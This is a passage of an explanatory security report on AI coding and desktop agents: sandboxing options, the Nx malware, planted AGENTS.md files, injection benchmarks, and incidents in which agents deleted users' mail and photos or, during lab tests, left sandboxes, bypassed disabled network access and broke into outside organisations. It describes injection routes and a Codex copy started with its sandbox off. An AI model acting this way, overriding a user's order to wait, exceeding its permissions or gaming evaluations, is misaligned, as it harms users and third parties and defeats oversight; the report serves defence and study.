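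Steinberger's team has since let users replace keys in the settings with references to a separate store, which keeps the keys out of prompts and logs. OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 30, hides passwords from the chat history and the model and can fetch them from the password manager 1Password, according to TechSpot. OpenClaw's own store still kept passwords unencrypted on disk. Encryption would give only limited protection, because malware could wait for OpenClaw to decrypt the passwords, much as Hagenah's tool did with Recall.

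### Bans, warnings and managed versions

A Meta executive told his team in February to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Enforcing such a ban requires the company to be able to find the program on its devices. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw by state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing leaks and deleted data. At about the same time, several Chinese local governments announced support for businesses built on OpenClaw.

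Companies also had mixed views of OpenClaw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared it to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a desktop version internally. Flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said every company needed an OpenClaw strategy. Nvidia also contributed a sandbox called OpenShell.

The Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai launched services based on OpenClaw. A managed version that runs on a provider's server keeps the assistant away from the user's disk, but the provider then holds the conversations and keys. A vendor's backing does not guarantee safety either. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested a variant called QClaw, and about 55% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 86% for attacks on stored credentials and 80% for attempts to send data out.

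One of OpenClaw's own maintainers gave the bluntest advice: people who don't understand a command line shouldn't use it.

### Repairs and defaults in late 2026

GitHub recorded 1,309 security reports about OpenClaw between January 10 and April 30, 2026. Steinberger's team published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. The team rejected 95 of the 109 reports that senders had marked critical. Steinberger complained, reasonably, that many reports showed only that OpenClaw can run commands, which it is designed to do.

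The rejection rate depends on what the project counts as a flaw. Its guide lists prompt injection among the findings it usually closes without action, unless the attacker also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other boundary. The white sentence in Anna's rental papers would not get past any such boundary, because a default installation has no sandbox, so the project would probably count a report about it as invalid. The 535 flaws published in under four months average nearly five a day, which is a lot for a program that holds people's passwords.

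Some of the worst flaws were in the sandbox. In April the security company Cyera disclosed four, since patched. In one, the OpenShell sandbox checked a file's destination before writing the file, and an attacker could change the destination between the two steps. An audit by the security company Trail of Bits found 24 more flaws, two of them serious and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) mentions a recurring fault in which the software checked a person's permission only when a task began, so the task could keep running after the owner withdrew that person's access. The developers fixed the audit's findings in version 2026.8.1, also known as 2.0.

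The project has clearly become better at repairing its security boundaries, but it still leaves the main one, sandboxing, off by default. TechSpot noted this default in version 2.0. In October, a blogger tested a later version on a Mac mini with sandboxing off, and the assistant read, changed and deleted files outside the folder the blogger had assigned to it, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026).

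These defaults also weaken Steinberger's objection to *Agents of Chaos*, a widely reported experiment from February. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw assistants for two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger said the researchers had disabled guardrails, given the assistants administrator rights and broad command access, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as normal. He is right about the guardrails and administrator rights, but OpenClaw runs with broad command access and no sandbox by default.

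### IBM's tests of two commercial systems

OpenClaw's security problems may come from its being a hobby project that grew too fast, and companies with formal security reviews may do better. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested this idea in 2025 with penetration tests, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, and published the results in 2026. They tested two proprietary assistants that had gone through a stricter development process than most open-source software.

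The first assistant read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. The testers had access to its code and worked on a copy in an isolated environment, where they acted as a stranger who could only view the project and write bug reports. They hid instructions inside a link with no visible text. A developer saw a blank space in the report, but the assistant received the raw text. When the developer tagged the report for analysis, the assistant followed the hidden instructions.

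The assistant could run only commands on an approved list. The list included *find*, which searches for files and can also start other programs. The developers had blocked the option that starts programs directly but overlooked another that asks for confirmation first, and the testers supplied the "y" themselves. They used this to open a connection from the assistant's container to their own server. The container had access to storage with copies of other projects that used the service.

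The second system let customers build their own chat assistants from ready-made tools. The testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside server. The model identified the code as possibly unsafe but still ran it. The container did not limit outgoing connections and held leftover certificates and internal addresses. It also kept files from earlier sessions, which another customer might be able to read.

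The developers of the first system had relied on consent, reasoning that users who tagged a bug report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." That is a poor defence when the user can't see the instruction. Their monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

Two systems are too few to show how common such flaws are, and neither ran on a personal laptop. The tests do show that a container may confine very little. Its effectiveness depended on whether it could reach the internet, which storage it could open and what earlier users had left inside.

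*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw, which resisted between 17% and 83% of them depending on the model. Adding an approval step raised the best result to 91.5%, but the study had not yet tested this step with real people as approvers. No configuration stopped even a third of the attempts to escape the sandbox.

### Five ways to confine an assistant

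A folder allow-list is the lightest option. OpenClaw can limit its file tools to one folder, but a command such as "delete this file" doesn't go through those tools, so the project's strict settings also forbid commands. By contrast, Claude Code's optional sandbox uses the operating system to limit the files and network addresses that commands can reach, but Anthropic's documentation warns that the sandbox doesn't cover everything in a session and leaves out some built-in tools.

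Running OpenClaw under a separate user account, like the one Windows creates for Copilot Actions, lets the operating system control which files the assistant can access. OpenClaw's guide recommends such an account for company use, with its own browser profile and logins.

A container goes further by giving programs their own view of the disk and network. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page, the assistant's tools run inside the container while the gateway stays outside. By default, the tools then have no access to Anna's folders or the network. This protection is strong but inconvenient, because installing software fails and Anna has to pass in by hand any key that a skill needs. Docker, which makes container software, describes how to run the whole assistant inside one of its sandboxes, with a proxy controlling network access. Its engineers had to write an extra script because OpenClaw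 did not use the proxy.

The container's protection depends on its settings, and OpenClaw at first accepted whatever settings it found. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) shows that someone who could change them could connect the container to the socket that controls Docker and use it to take over the host. The fix included a new 208-line module that rejects dangerous settings.

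Users may also think that they have a sandbox when they don't. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) states that recent versions automatically run commands in the sandbox if the necessary software is present, but according to the project's pages, the user must turn sandboxing on. A beginner would do better to trust the project's pages and run OpenClaw's built-in security check, which flagged the missing sandbox in the October test.

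A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system, so malware that takes over that system still has to break through the software beneath it. Trail of Bits now warns against assuming that a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced assistant. A virtual machine also wouldn't help against a flawed shared service like the one in OpenAI's test sandboxes.

Running OpenClaw on a separate computer, often a Mac mini, also avoids shared hardware. But if Anna pairs her laptop with the gateway so that the assistant can work there too, the gateway can run commands on the laptop, which can undo the separation.

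| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder allow-list | File tools opening anything outside the chosen folders | Commands, unless the user forbids them; the network; everything in the chosen folders | Little at first; a great deal once the user forbids commands |
| Separate user account | The user's private files, saved passwords and browser logins | The network; shared folders; flaws that give administrator rights | The user must share files, and the assistant can't use programs in which the user is logged in |
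| Container | Files outside the shared folders; the network, if the container has none | Shared folders; bad settings; flaws in the system kernel; a gateway left outside | Failed installations, keys to pass in by hand, usually no desktop programs |
| Virtual machine | Much the same, plus most attacks on the device's own kernel | Shared folders; the network; flaws in the virtual machine software | Memory, disk space and setup time; no access to the user's desktop |
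| Separate computer | Access to anything stored only on the main device | Accounts signed in on the second computer; the home network; any device the user pairs with it | A second machine to buy and maintain; copying files back and forth |

None of these measures protects an online account that the assistant may use. When OpenClaw deleted messages in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, the mail was on a server, so a sandbox around the assistant would not have protected it.

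### What full access is good for

The argument for full access is that it lets an assistant do more of what people want. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems more fun and interesting but also more dangerous, and called this their "fundamental tension." Steinberger adds that tighter security has already taken some features away from ordinary users, mostly to stop threats that people with one private machine will never face. An older problem is that nobody can list in advance all the permissions an assistant will need. If Anna has to share every folder and copy every key, she may find it quicker to do the job herself.

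The table supports this for some jobs. An assistant on another computer can't repair the printer settings on Anna's laptop or work in an accounting program that is open on her screen. But it can answer mail, keep a calendar, book trips and search the web about as well from a Mac mini as from her laptop, because these tasks run on servers. Even for work on the device, the *TClone* measurements suggest that full access goes mostly unused, since assistants touched only a tiny part of the disk. Full access mainly saves users the trouble of deciding what to share, a real but small benefit compared with the risk of exposing every file and saved password on the laptop.

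Online accounts are harder to protect, because an assistant that handles Anna's mail has to read messages from strangers and send replies, which is almost all an attacker needs. The project advises having a second assistant, with no tools, read untrusted text and pass on a summary. This should help, although an attacker's request might survive in the summary. Another measure is to give the assistant its own mail address and forward only what it needs. OpenClaw's guide likewise advises companies not to sign the assistant's machine in to personal Apple or Google accounts. If Anna followed that advice at home, her assistant could no longer search ten years of mail for a receipt. But whoever controls her main mailbox can also reset the passwords to most of her other accounts, whichever computer the assistant runs on.

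## Malware and planted files that give orders to an installed assistant

An attacker can use an assistant that is already installed on a device. In August 2025, malware on programmers' computers started the AI assistants it found there and had them look for files worth stealing. In October 2026, a security company reported an attack that relied on a text file in a Downloads folder.

### The tampered Nx package

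Nx is a free tool for building and testing large software projects. People download it about four million times a week from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. At 10:32 pm UTC on August 26, 2025, attackers published a version of Nx that contained malware. They published seven more over the next two hours or so.

The attackers could do this because they had stolen the token that the Nx team used for publishing. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, traces the theft to an automated check that ran on GitHub whenever someone proposed a change to Nx. The check copied the proposal's title into a command, so any command hidden in the title would run. The team had removed the check from the project's main branch, but an old branch still had it, and the attackers probably used that copy. The check had no access to secrets, but it could start the team's publishing process, which held the token.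 The attackers altered that process to send them the token.

A package on npm can run a script as soon as someone installs it. The attackers' script quit on Windows, but on Macs and Linux computers it collected login tokens for GitHub and npm, keys for logging in to servers, and settings where programmers often keep passwords. It then created a public repository (a GitHub project folder that anyone can read) in the victim's account and uploaded everything there. It also changed the victim's start-up files so that each new terminal window would try to shut the computer down.

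Some victims never chose to install the new version of Nx. Nx Console, an add-on for a code editor, checked version numbers by downloading and running the latest Nx, so for a few hours, opening the editor could be enough to run the malware.

A user warned the Nx team two hours after the first release. Kurmi says the attack lasted about five hours and 20 minutes, while Strumpflohner says four hours in *S1ngularity*, the team's own account. Both figures fit the timeline, because npm removed the packages after about four hours and the team shut the attackers out an hour later.

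### How much the assistants found

The script also looked for the terminal assistants Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with an option that skips approval prompts and gave it a written request to search the disk for files likely to contain secrets and list their locations.

The makers provide this option for people who want an assistant to work unattended, but any program running under Anna's account can also use it.

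*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the malware published secrets from more than 1,700 users. Wiz and others verified over 2,000 distinct secrets among them. In a second wave, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. The repositories came from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations, and contained thousands more valid passwords and keys. From August 31, attackers used two hijacked accounts to publish over 500 more repositories from a single organisation.

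GitHub might have prevented much of the second wave by cancelling the stolen tokens sooner. It hid the leaked repositories on the morning of August 27, but almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked a day later. The second wave was discovered that evening, and GitHub didn't cancel most of the tokens until the 29th or 30th. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority hadn't known that the attack affected them.

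The assistants contributed little to the attack. About half of the victims had one installed, and many of those installations had run out of credit or weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini, by default, could open files only in its working folder. In many other runs, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, fewer than a quarter of the attempts sent data out. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files it examined.

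The attack would therefore have been nearly as bad on computers with no assistant. An ordinary script can collect a GitHub token because it can be written to look in the right places. But the attackers seem to have been learning. They used three wordings of the request in about two hours, and the one that presented the search as an authorised security test led to more refusals. A later attacker can start from the wordings that worked.

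The Nx team now approves every release by hand, and npm no longer accepts Nx packages published with a token. Kurmi recommends that companies wait two days before accepting a new version of any package, because researchers discover most such attacks within 24 hours. That wait would have kept out the Nx malware. None of these measures stops other malware from starting an assistant with its approval prompts turned off.

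### A text file in the Downloads folder

The attackers in the Nx case had to get a program onto the victim's computer. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes an attack that arrived as text. Forever sells software that monitors AI assistants, and on one customer's computer it stopped a coding assistant from installing function-color, an npm package known to be malicious. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to install the package to a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder.

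AGENTS.md is a text file of instructions that an assistant reads and follows automatically when it opens a folder. Programmers use it to explain, for example, how to test a project, so that they don't have to repeat it in every conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, reads the file before it starts work. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*. Claude Code also checks every folder above the one where it starts, so an instruction file in Downloads can affect work in any folder inside Downloads.

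In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026), the planted file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented the malicious package as one of the tools to set up before the user's task. Markovic explains that the file's length and dull tone helped, because agents refuse a short request to install the package.

Nobody knows how the customer's file got there. Weizman and Samet demonstrated one possible route with a web page that saves a file to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click, under a name that the page's owner chooses.

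Suppose Anna visits such a page. In Chrome, Edge or Firefox, she sees the usual notice of a finished download, while Brave asks for her approval first. If she opens the file, she finds several pages of advice on writing software. A week later she starts Codex in her Downloads folder to sort some invoices, and Codex begins by setting up a few tools, which she could easily take for a normal part of the job. If an assistant was browsing for her, she may not even have seen the download notice.

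In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. It first added an entry to settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions would run the command too, whichever folder Anna opened. Codex's sandbox blocked network access, but Codex got around this by starting a second copy of itself with an option that turned off the sandbox and approvals. The security engineer Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, writes that the planted file contained instructions to do this, whereas Cornelißen quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote the option itself. If Forever is right, a scanner that searches instruction files for dangerous options would have missed this one.

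Claude Code was harder to fool. Weizman and Samet wrote a CLAUDE.md file instructing Claude Code to change a setting, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway. The change sent all of Claude Code's requests and the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts. The researchers could then use the account as if they were its owner. They could also use their server to reply in place of Anthropic's model and make Claude Code run commands in the next session. In about a fifth of the attempts, they ran commands within the same session.

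### Who else has confirmed it

OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Both companies advise people to start their assistants in a specific project's folder. Weizman and Samet themselves think neither company has anything to patch, since an assistant that follows an instruction file is working as designed. But the companies should take more responsibility, because they decide which folders their assistants trust and could treat Downloads differently.

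Forever gains from alarm about assistants, so outside confirmation matters. The companies' documentation confirms that the assistants read these files at the start of a session. BleepingComputer, a security news site, visited the demonstration page and received an AGENTS.md file containing harmless text, as David reports. But the customer's case, the success rates and the claim that about half of Forever's customers run a coding assistant in Downloads come only from Forever.

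The tests were also milder than the headline rate suggests. Most of the Codex runs used a stand-in that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package just once, in a virtual machine. David notes that the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file used a Mac utility to start the installation. This package might have done little on a Mac, so an attacker targeting Macs might need to name a different one, which would be easy.

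Google Cloud provides better evidence that criminals use files of this general kind. It describes a settings file in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. When someone opens the folder, a code editor reads the file, which leads to the download of hidden code. Antivirus products missed the file for several days before an analyst at Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, confirmed that it was malicious. The file targeted the editor, so the attack did not depend on tricking a language model.

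Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a related weakness in text files that companies publish for assistants to read. Researchers scanned 6,214 web domains of large companies and defence contractors and found 120 such files that pointed to software packages or web domains nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and uploaded harmless test packages. Within an hour, a computer had run one and contacted their server. The companies had written the files in good faith, but an attacker could have exploited them by registering the missing names.

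### Text in place of a program

Most defences on a device check programs. Antivirus software scans them, and the operating system asks the user before it runs one downloaded from the internet. It may also check the program's digital signature, which shows who made the program and that nobody has altered it since. An attacker's new program has to get past all of these checks.

An attacker who plants an instruction file adds only text to the device. Codex, which Anna installed on purpose, acts on that text. Its valid signature proves who made Codex, but not who wrote the instructions it follows. Malicious skills for OpenClaw exploit the same weakness, although users install those on purpose. Sellers also exploit it when they plant product recommendations in web pages.

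Attackers have long misused an operating system's built-in administration tools for much the same reason, but those tools require exact commands, so the attacker has to know how the victim's computer is set up. An assistant can work from a rough description and adapt when something fails, as Codex did when its sandbox blocked it.

Wiz points out that AI makes malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but also adds more steps that can fail. The model may be unavailable, refuse the request or carry it out badly.

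Some attacks that use planted text also need a malicious program. In the Downloads case, the instructions led to a malicious package, which Forever's monitoring caught and which antivirus software or a list of known bad packages could also catch. The Claude Code attack would be harder to stop this way, because it needed only a changed setting to steal the login token.

### How often models follow planted instructions

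*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants follow instructions planted in their working environment. The researchers gave 19 language models up to 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug, organising files or setting up a server. Each model worked in a container and issued one command at a time. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, including stealing a private key, creating an administrator account and installing a poisoned package. They planted these in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and the text that programs print to the terminal.

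Each run received two scores. For the first, a language model judged whether the planted text had influenced what the assistant did. Merely noticing or quoting the text didn't count. For the second, automatic checks looked for traces such as a changed file or a connection to the attacker's server. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to the language model and 15.4% according to the automatic checks, averaged across the models tested.

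| Model | Success rate, judge | Success rate, automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate from the judge, 3.2%, but only because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. None of the 19 was a leading model of late 2026, so the rates are only a rough guide to how the models people use now would behave. GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, which followed the attacker in 8.4% of runs, so the results don't suggest that models will stop following planted text simply because they become more capable.

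GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as something it had to do before the user's task, and then did both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would usually get the result they had asked for and have no reason to look further. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs.

The judge may also have missed some successful attacks. Human reviewers checked 219 runs and decided that the assistant had followed the planted text in 60 of those they could score. The judge missed 24 of those 60. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included many runs on which automated judges disagreed, so the judge's error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

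However, the models were tested in a simple program that gave them only a command line. When the researchers replayed 456 previously successful attacks in Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex, only 102 (22.4%) worked again, so the program around the model evidently strongly affects whether an attack succeeds.

Less reassuringly, nobody had adapted those attacks to the two products, while real attackers can keep rewriting their text until it works. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found that attacks tuned this way can get past many published defences. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a public competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, in which participants successfully attacked all 13 models, including leading systems with their usual protections.

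The type of file may explain much of the gap between these rates and Forever's 90%. INFUSE mostly adds a few lines to material that the assistant reads as part of its work and should treat as information, whereas an instruction file is supposed to contain orders. READMEs, the introductory files that explain how to install a project, fall in between. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which hidden instructions in these files led assistants to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases.

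### Many attempts at a low rate

Even a model that nearly always ignores planted text can be risky to use, because attackers can try again. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

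Suppose each attack has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, and an assistant encounters 100 attacks over a year. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To bring that below 5%, the chance of success per attack would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. If a model reliably recognizes a particular text, showing it that text a hundred times gains the attacker very little, and the formula overstates the risk. The formula fits better when the attacker varies the wording. Someone who plants a file on many computers doesn't care which assistant follows the instructions, and each extra copy takes almost no effort.

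A single success can also be enough. In Forever's Codex test, the changed setting would have affected every later session. Even if Anna's assistant ignored every later planted file, it could still run the attacker's command each time she opened the assistant.

### Warnings and approvals

The simplest defence against planted text is to warn the model about it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a set of tasks and attacks where models were especially vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 58.2% of the time. Explicit instructions not to obey planted text cut the rate to 14.3%, while separate models that screen text for danger cut it only to about 44%. The warning takes little effort and is clearly worth adding, but at a 14% success rate, an attacker who can try several times still has a good chance of getting through. The warning also made one model noticeably worse at its normal tasks, though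 it improved two others.

Some assistants ask the user whether to trust a folder before they follow the instructions inside. This works for a project folder, whose contents the user can look through once and then mostly control, but it works badly for Downloads, where a planted file can arrive months after the user trusted the folder. Codex follows instruction files only in trusted folders, but Markovic reports that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. An assistant could instead ask again whenever an instruction file is new or has changed, which would be a small nuisance in most projects.

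The warnings for downloaded programs don't help here, because they appear when someone tries to run a program, and an assistant only reads the text file. Browsers generally attach the hidden mark that triggers these warnings to every file they download, including text files. An assistant could look for that mark and refuse to follow a marked instruction file until the user agreed. This would block the route that Weizman and Samet demonstrated. It would give much less protection for projects that programmers copy with Git, the usual tool for sharing code, since Git doesn't add the mark.

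Approval prompts are the last chance to stop a command before it runs. Their value depends on how often people approve harmful requests, which Forever's tests don't measure. Cornelißen credits Claude Code's prompt with stopping the attack in half of the attempts. But according to Markovic, Claude also often refused the change by itself, so the figure combines the model's refusals with the effect of the prompt and doesn't show what share of attacks a tired person would catch.

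That share is likely to be lower. The request in the Claude Code test was for a small change to a project's settings, with a plausible explanation about a company gateway. To judge it, Anna would have to know what the setting did and whether her company had such a gateway. She would be more likely to catch a request that plainly didn't belong to her task, such as installing a JavaScript package while sorting invoices. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to her, with p as the chance that she approves a harmful request. Every needless prompt about a harmless command probably raises p slightly.

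Approvals also don't help if an attacker can turn them off. The Nx malware started the assistants without them, and Codex started its second copy the same way. An option that disables every check should at least require something that neither malware nor the assistant can supply, such as an administrator's password. Claude Code requires confirmation before it will skip approvals, and this was one reason runs failed among the Nx victims.

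Limits on what an assistant can reach can work even when nobody recognizes a bad instruction. Gemini's restriction to its working folder blocked almost a quarter of its runs in the Nx attack, although nobody had designed it to stop that malware. For a quick job on a downloaded file, Cornelißen suggests making an empty folder and starting the assistant there. The new folder has to be outside Downloads, or Claude Code will still find an instruction file in Downloads. If an assistant has already read a planted file, deleting the file isn't enough, because any settings it changed stay changed and a stolen login token keeps working until its owner replaces it.

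## Assistants that did damage without an attacker

An assistant can do harm even when it follows only its user's instructions. In 2025 and 2026, assistants deleted mail, photographs and the contents of a disk while doing routine tasks for their users. Models being tested at three AI companies also broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests.

### An inbox, a disk and a photo folder

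In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw on her email. OpenClaw is an assistant that runs with the full rights of the user who installs it. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 messages without waiting for her approval.

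Yue told it to stop, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* adds that the assistant apologised and promised not to do it again. It is unclear whether she got the messages back, but she may well have, since mail services usually keep deleted messages for some weeks.

The size of the inbox probably caused the mistake. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program around it replaces the earlier part with a summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* calls this context compaction, and Yue's order to wait apparently got lost in it. The test inbox had been too small to reveal the problem. Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she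 could find in the assistant's files, but wrote that she might have missed one.

Her order to wait was only a sentence in the model's input, and the assistant had permission to delete her mail the whole time. Gmail and some other services let a user grant permission to read mail but not to delete it, and that limit still applies if a summary of the model's input leaves it out.

Tassos M., a photographer in Greece, lost far more in late 2025. By his account on Reddit, he was building a picture-sorting program with Antigravity, Google's coding assistant, in a mode that ran commands without asking. When he asked it to clear the project's temporary files, it ran the deletion command on the root of his D: drive instead of the project's folder, and the files were gone before he noticed. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and recovery software didn't bring back his pictures and videos.

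In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, to tidy his wife's desktop, and he approved its request to delete temporary Office files. By his online account, it also deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs and reported this only afterwards. The photographs weren't in the Trash, and iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already synced the deletion. But iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, and Apple's support staff showed him how to restore the photographs.

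Davidov had read the prompt and given a sensible answer. He approved a description of the deletion, but the command that followed didn't match it.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

AI companies test how well their models can hack, partly to decide which safeguards a public release needs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking such a test left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when a model left a message for other models that it had no permission to contact.

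Some staff saw such messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who handled later alarms didn't know about the message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the models' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI's security team repaired it, and the tests resumed.

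The models turned to Hugging Face around July 10. Its security staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, and investigators connected it to the intrusion the next day.

By then the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors. OpenAI (2026) also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services.

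The tasks were part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another. The models rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they reasoned. Earlier training had also rewarded models for reaching a result by unintended means. Many of the models already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score that answer.

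### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text in a made-up company's network. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

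One model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 systems ran it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it found there to gain further access. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

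Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a batch of records that its first search had missed. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup kept it from quitting. It then broke into an outside system and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

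Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had also broken into another company during a test. Irregular had run that test too. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, who advises companies on software flaws, said she was taken aback by how long the three companies took to notice and that they hadn't been watching in real time.

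At the start of October, OpenAI was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to a Reuters story carried in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a notice doesn't mean that anyone's system was compromised or that a model saw private information. OpenAI also sends notices about models that posted spam on a website, and it had found no other case as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

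More worryingly, one of these models had been asked to look up public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, not to hack anything. Four of the organisations were Australian government bodies.

| What the models did | Who discovered it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face from about July 10 | Hugging Face's security staff | Six days at most |
| Misused OpenAI's research systems from May 12 | Some staff in late May; alerts on June 27 and July 19 | Almost ten weeks until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
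| Got into Australian government websites in June | OpenAI, reviewing old records in mid-August | About two months, then up to six weeks more before the agencies heard |
| Broke into three organisations, the earliest in April | Anthropic, reviewing old records in July | Roughly three months for the earliest |
| Broke into a fourth organisation in January | Anthropic, in August | About seven months |

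Each Claude run lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to step in.

### Why the cases look alike from outside

A security analyst couldn't have determined the cause from the events on the Davidovs' computer, as with the tax return in the log on Anna's laptop. A legitimate program deleted files that the owner's account had permission to delete, and no malicious file was involved.

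A valid access token also doesn't show whether it came from a customer, a thief, or a model trying to pass a test, because it works for whoever presents it. At Hugging Face, the models began with tokens that other people had left exposed on the internet.

The resemblance has limits, though. OpenAI's models also exploited unknown software flaws, and one of Anthropic's scanned about 9,000 addresses, which is odd behaviour for any office program. An alert analyst or a good rule could catch that, but deleting 200 old emails is harder to spot because it looks like routine tidying.

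### A fault or an insider

Some security specialists see nothing very new in these incidents. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that they are more about containment than about attackers, and that long-established security basics still determine the outcome. Irregular likewise told Reuters that Meta's model hadn't escaped from a sandbox, since somebody had left the internet connection open, according to CyberInsider's *Meta says AI model hacked third party company during cyber testing*. On this view, an assistant that wipes a disk has a bug, like any program that deletes the wrong folder, so the user restores a backup and the developer fixes the bug.

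*AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) classes AI assistants as insiders because they hold legitimate credentials and improvise. Companies use "insider" for an employee or contractor who does harm with access that the company gave them.

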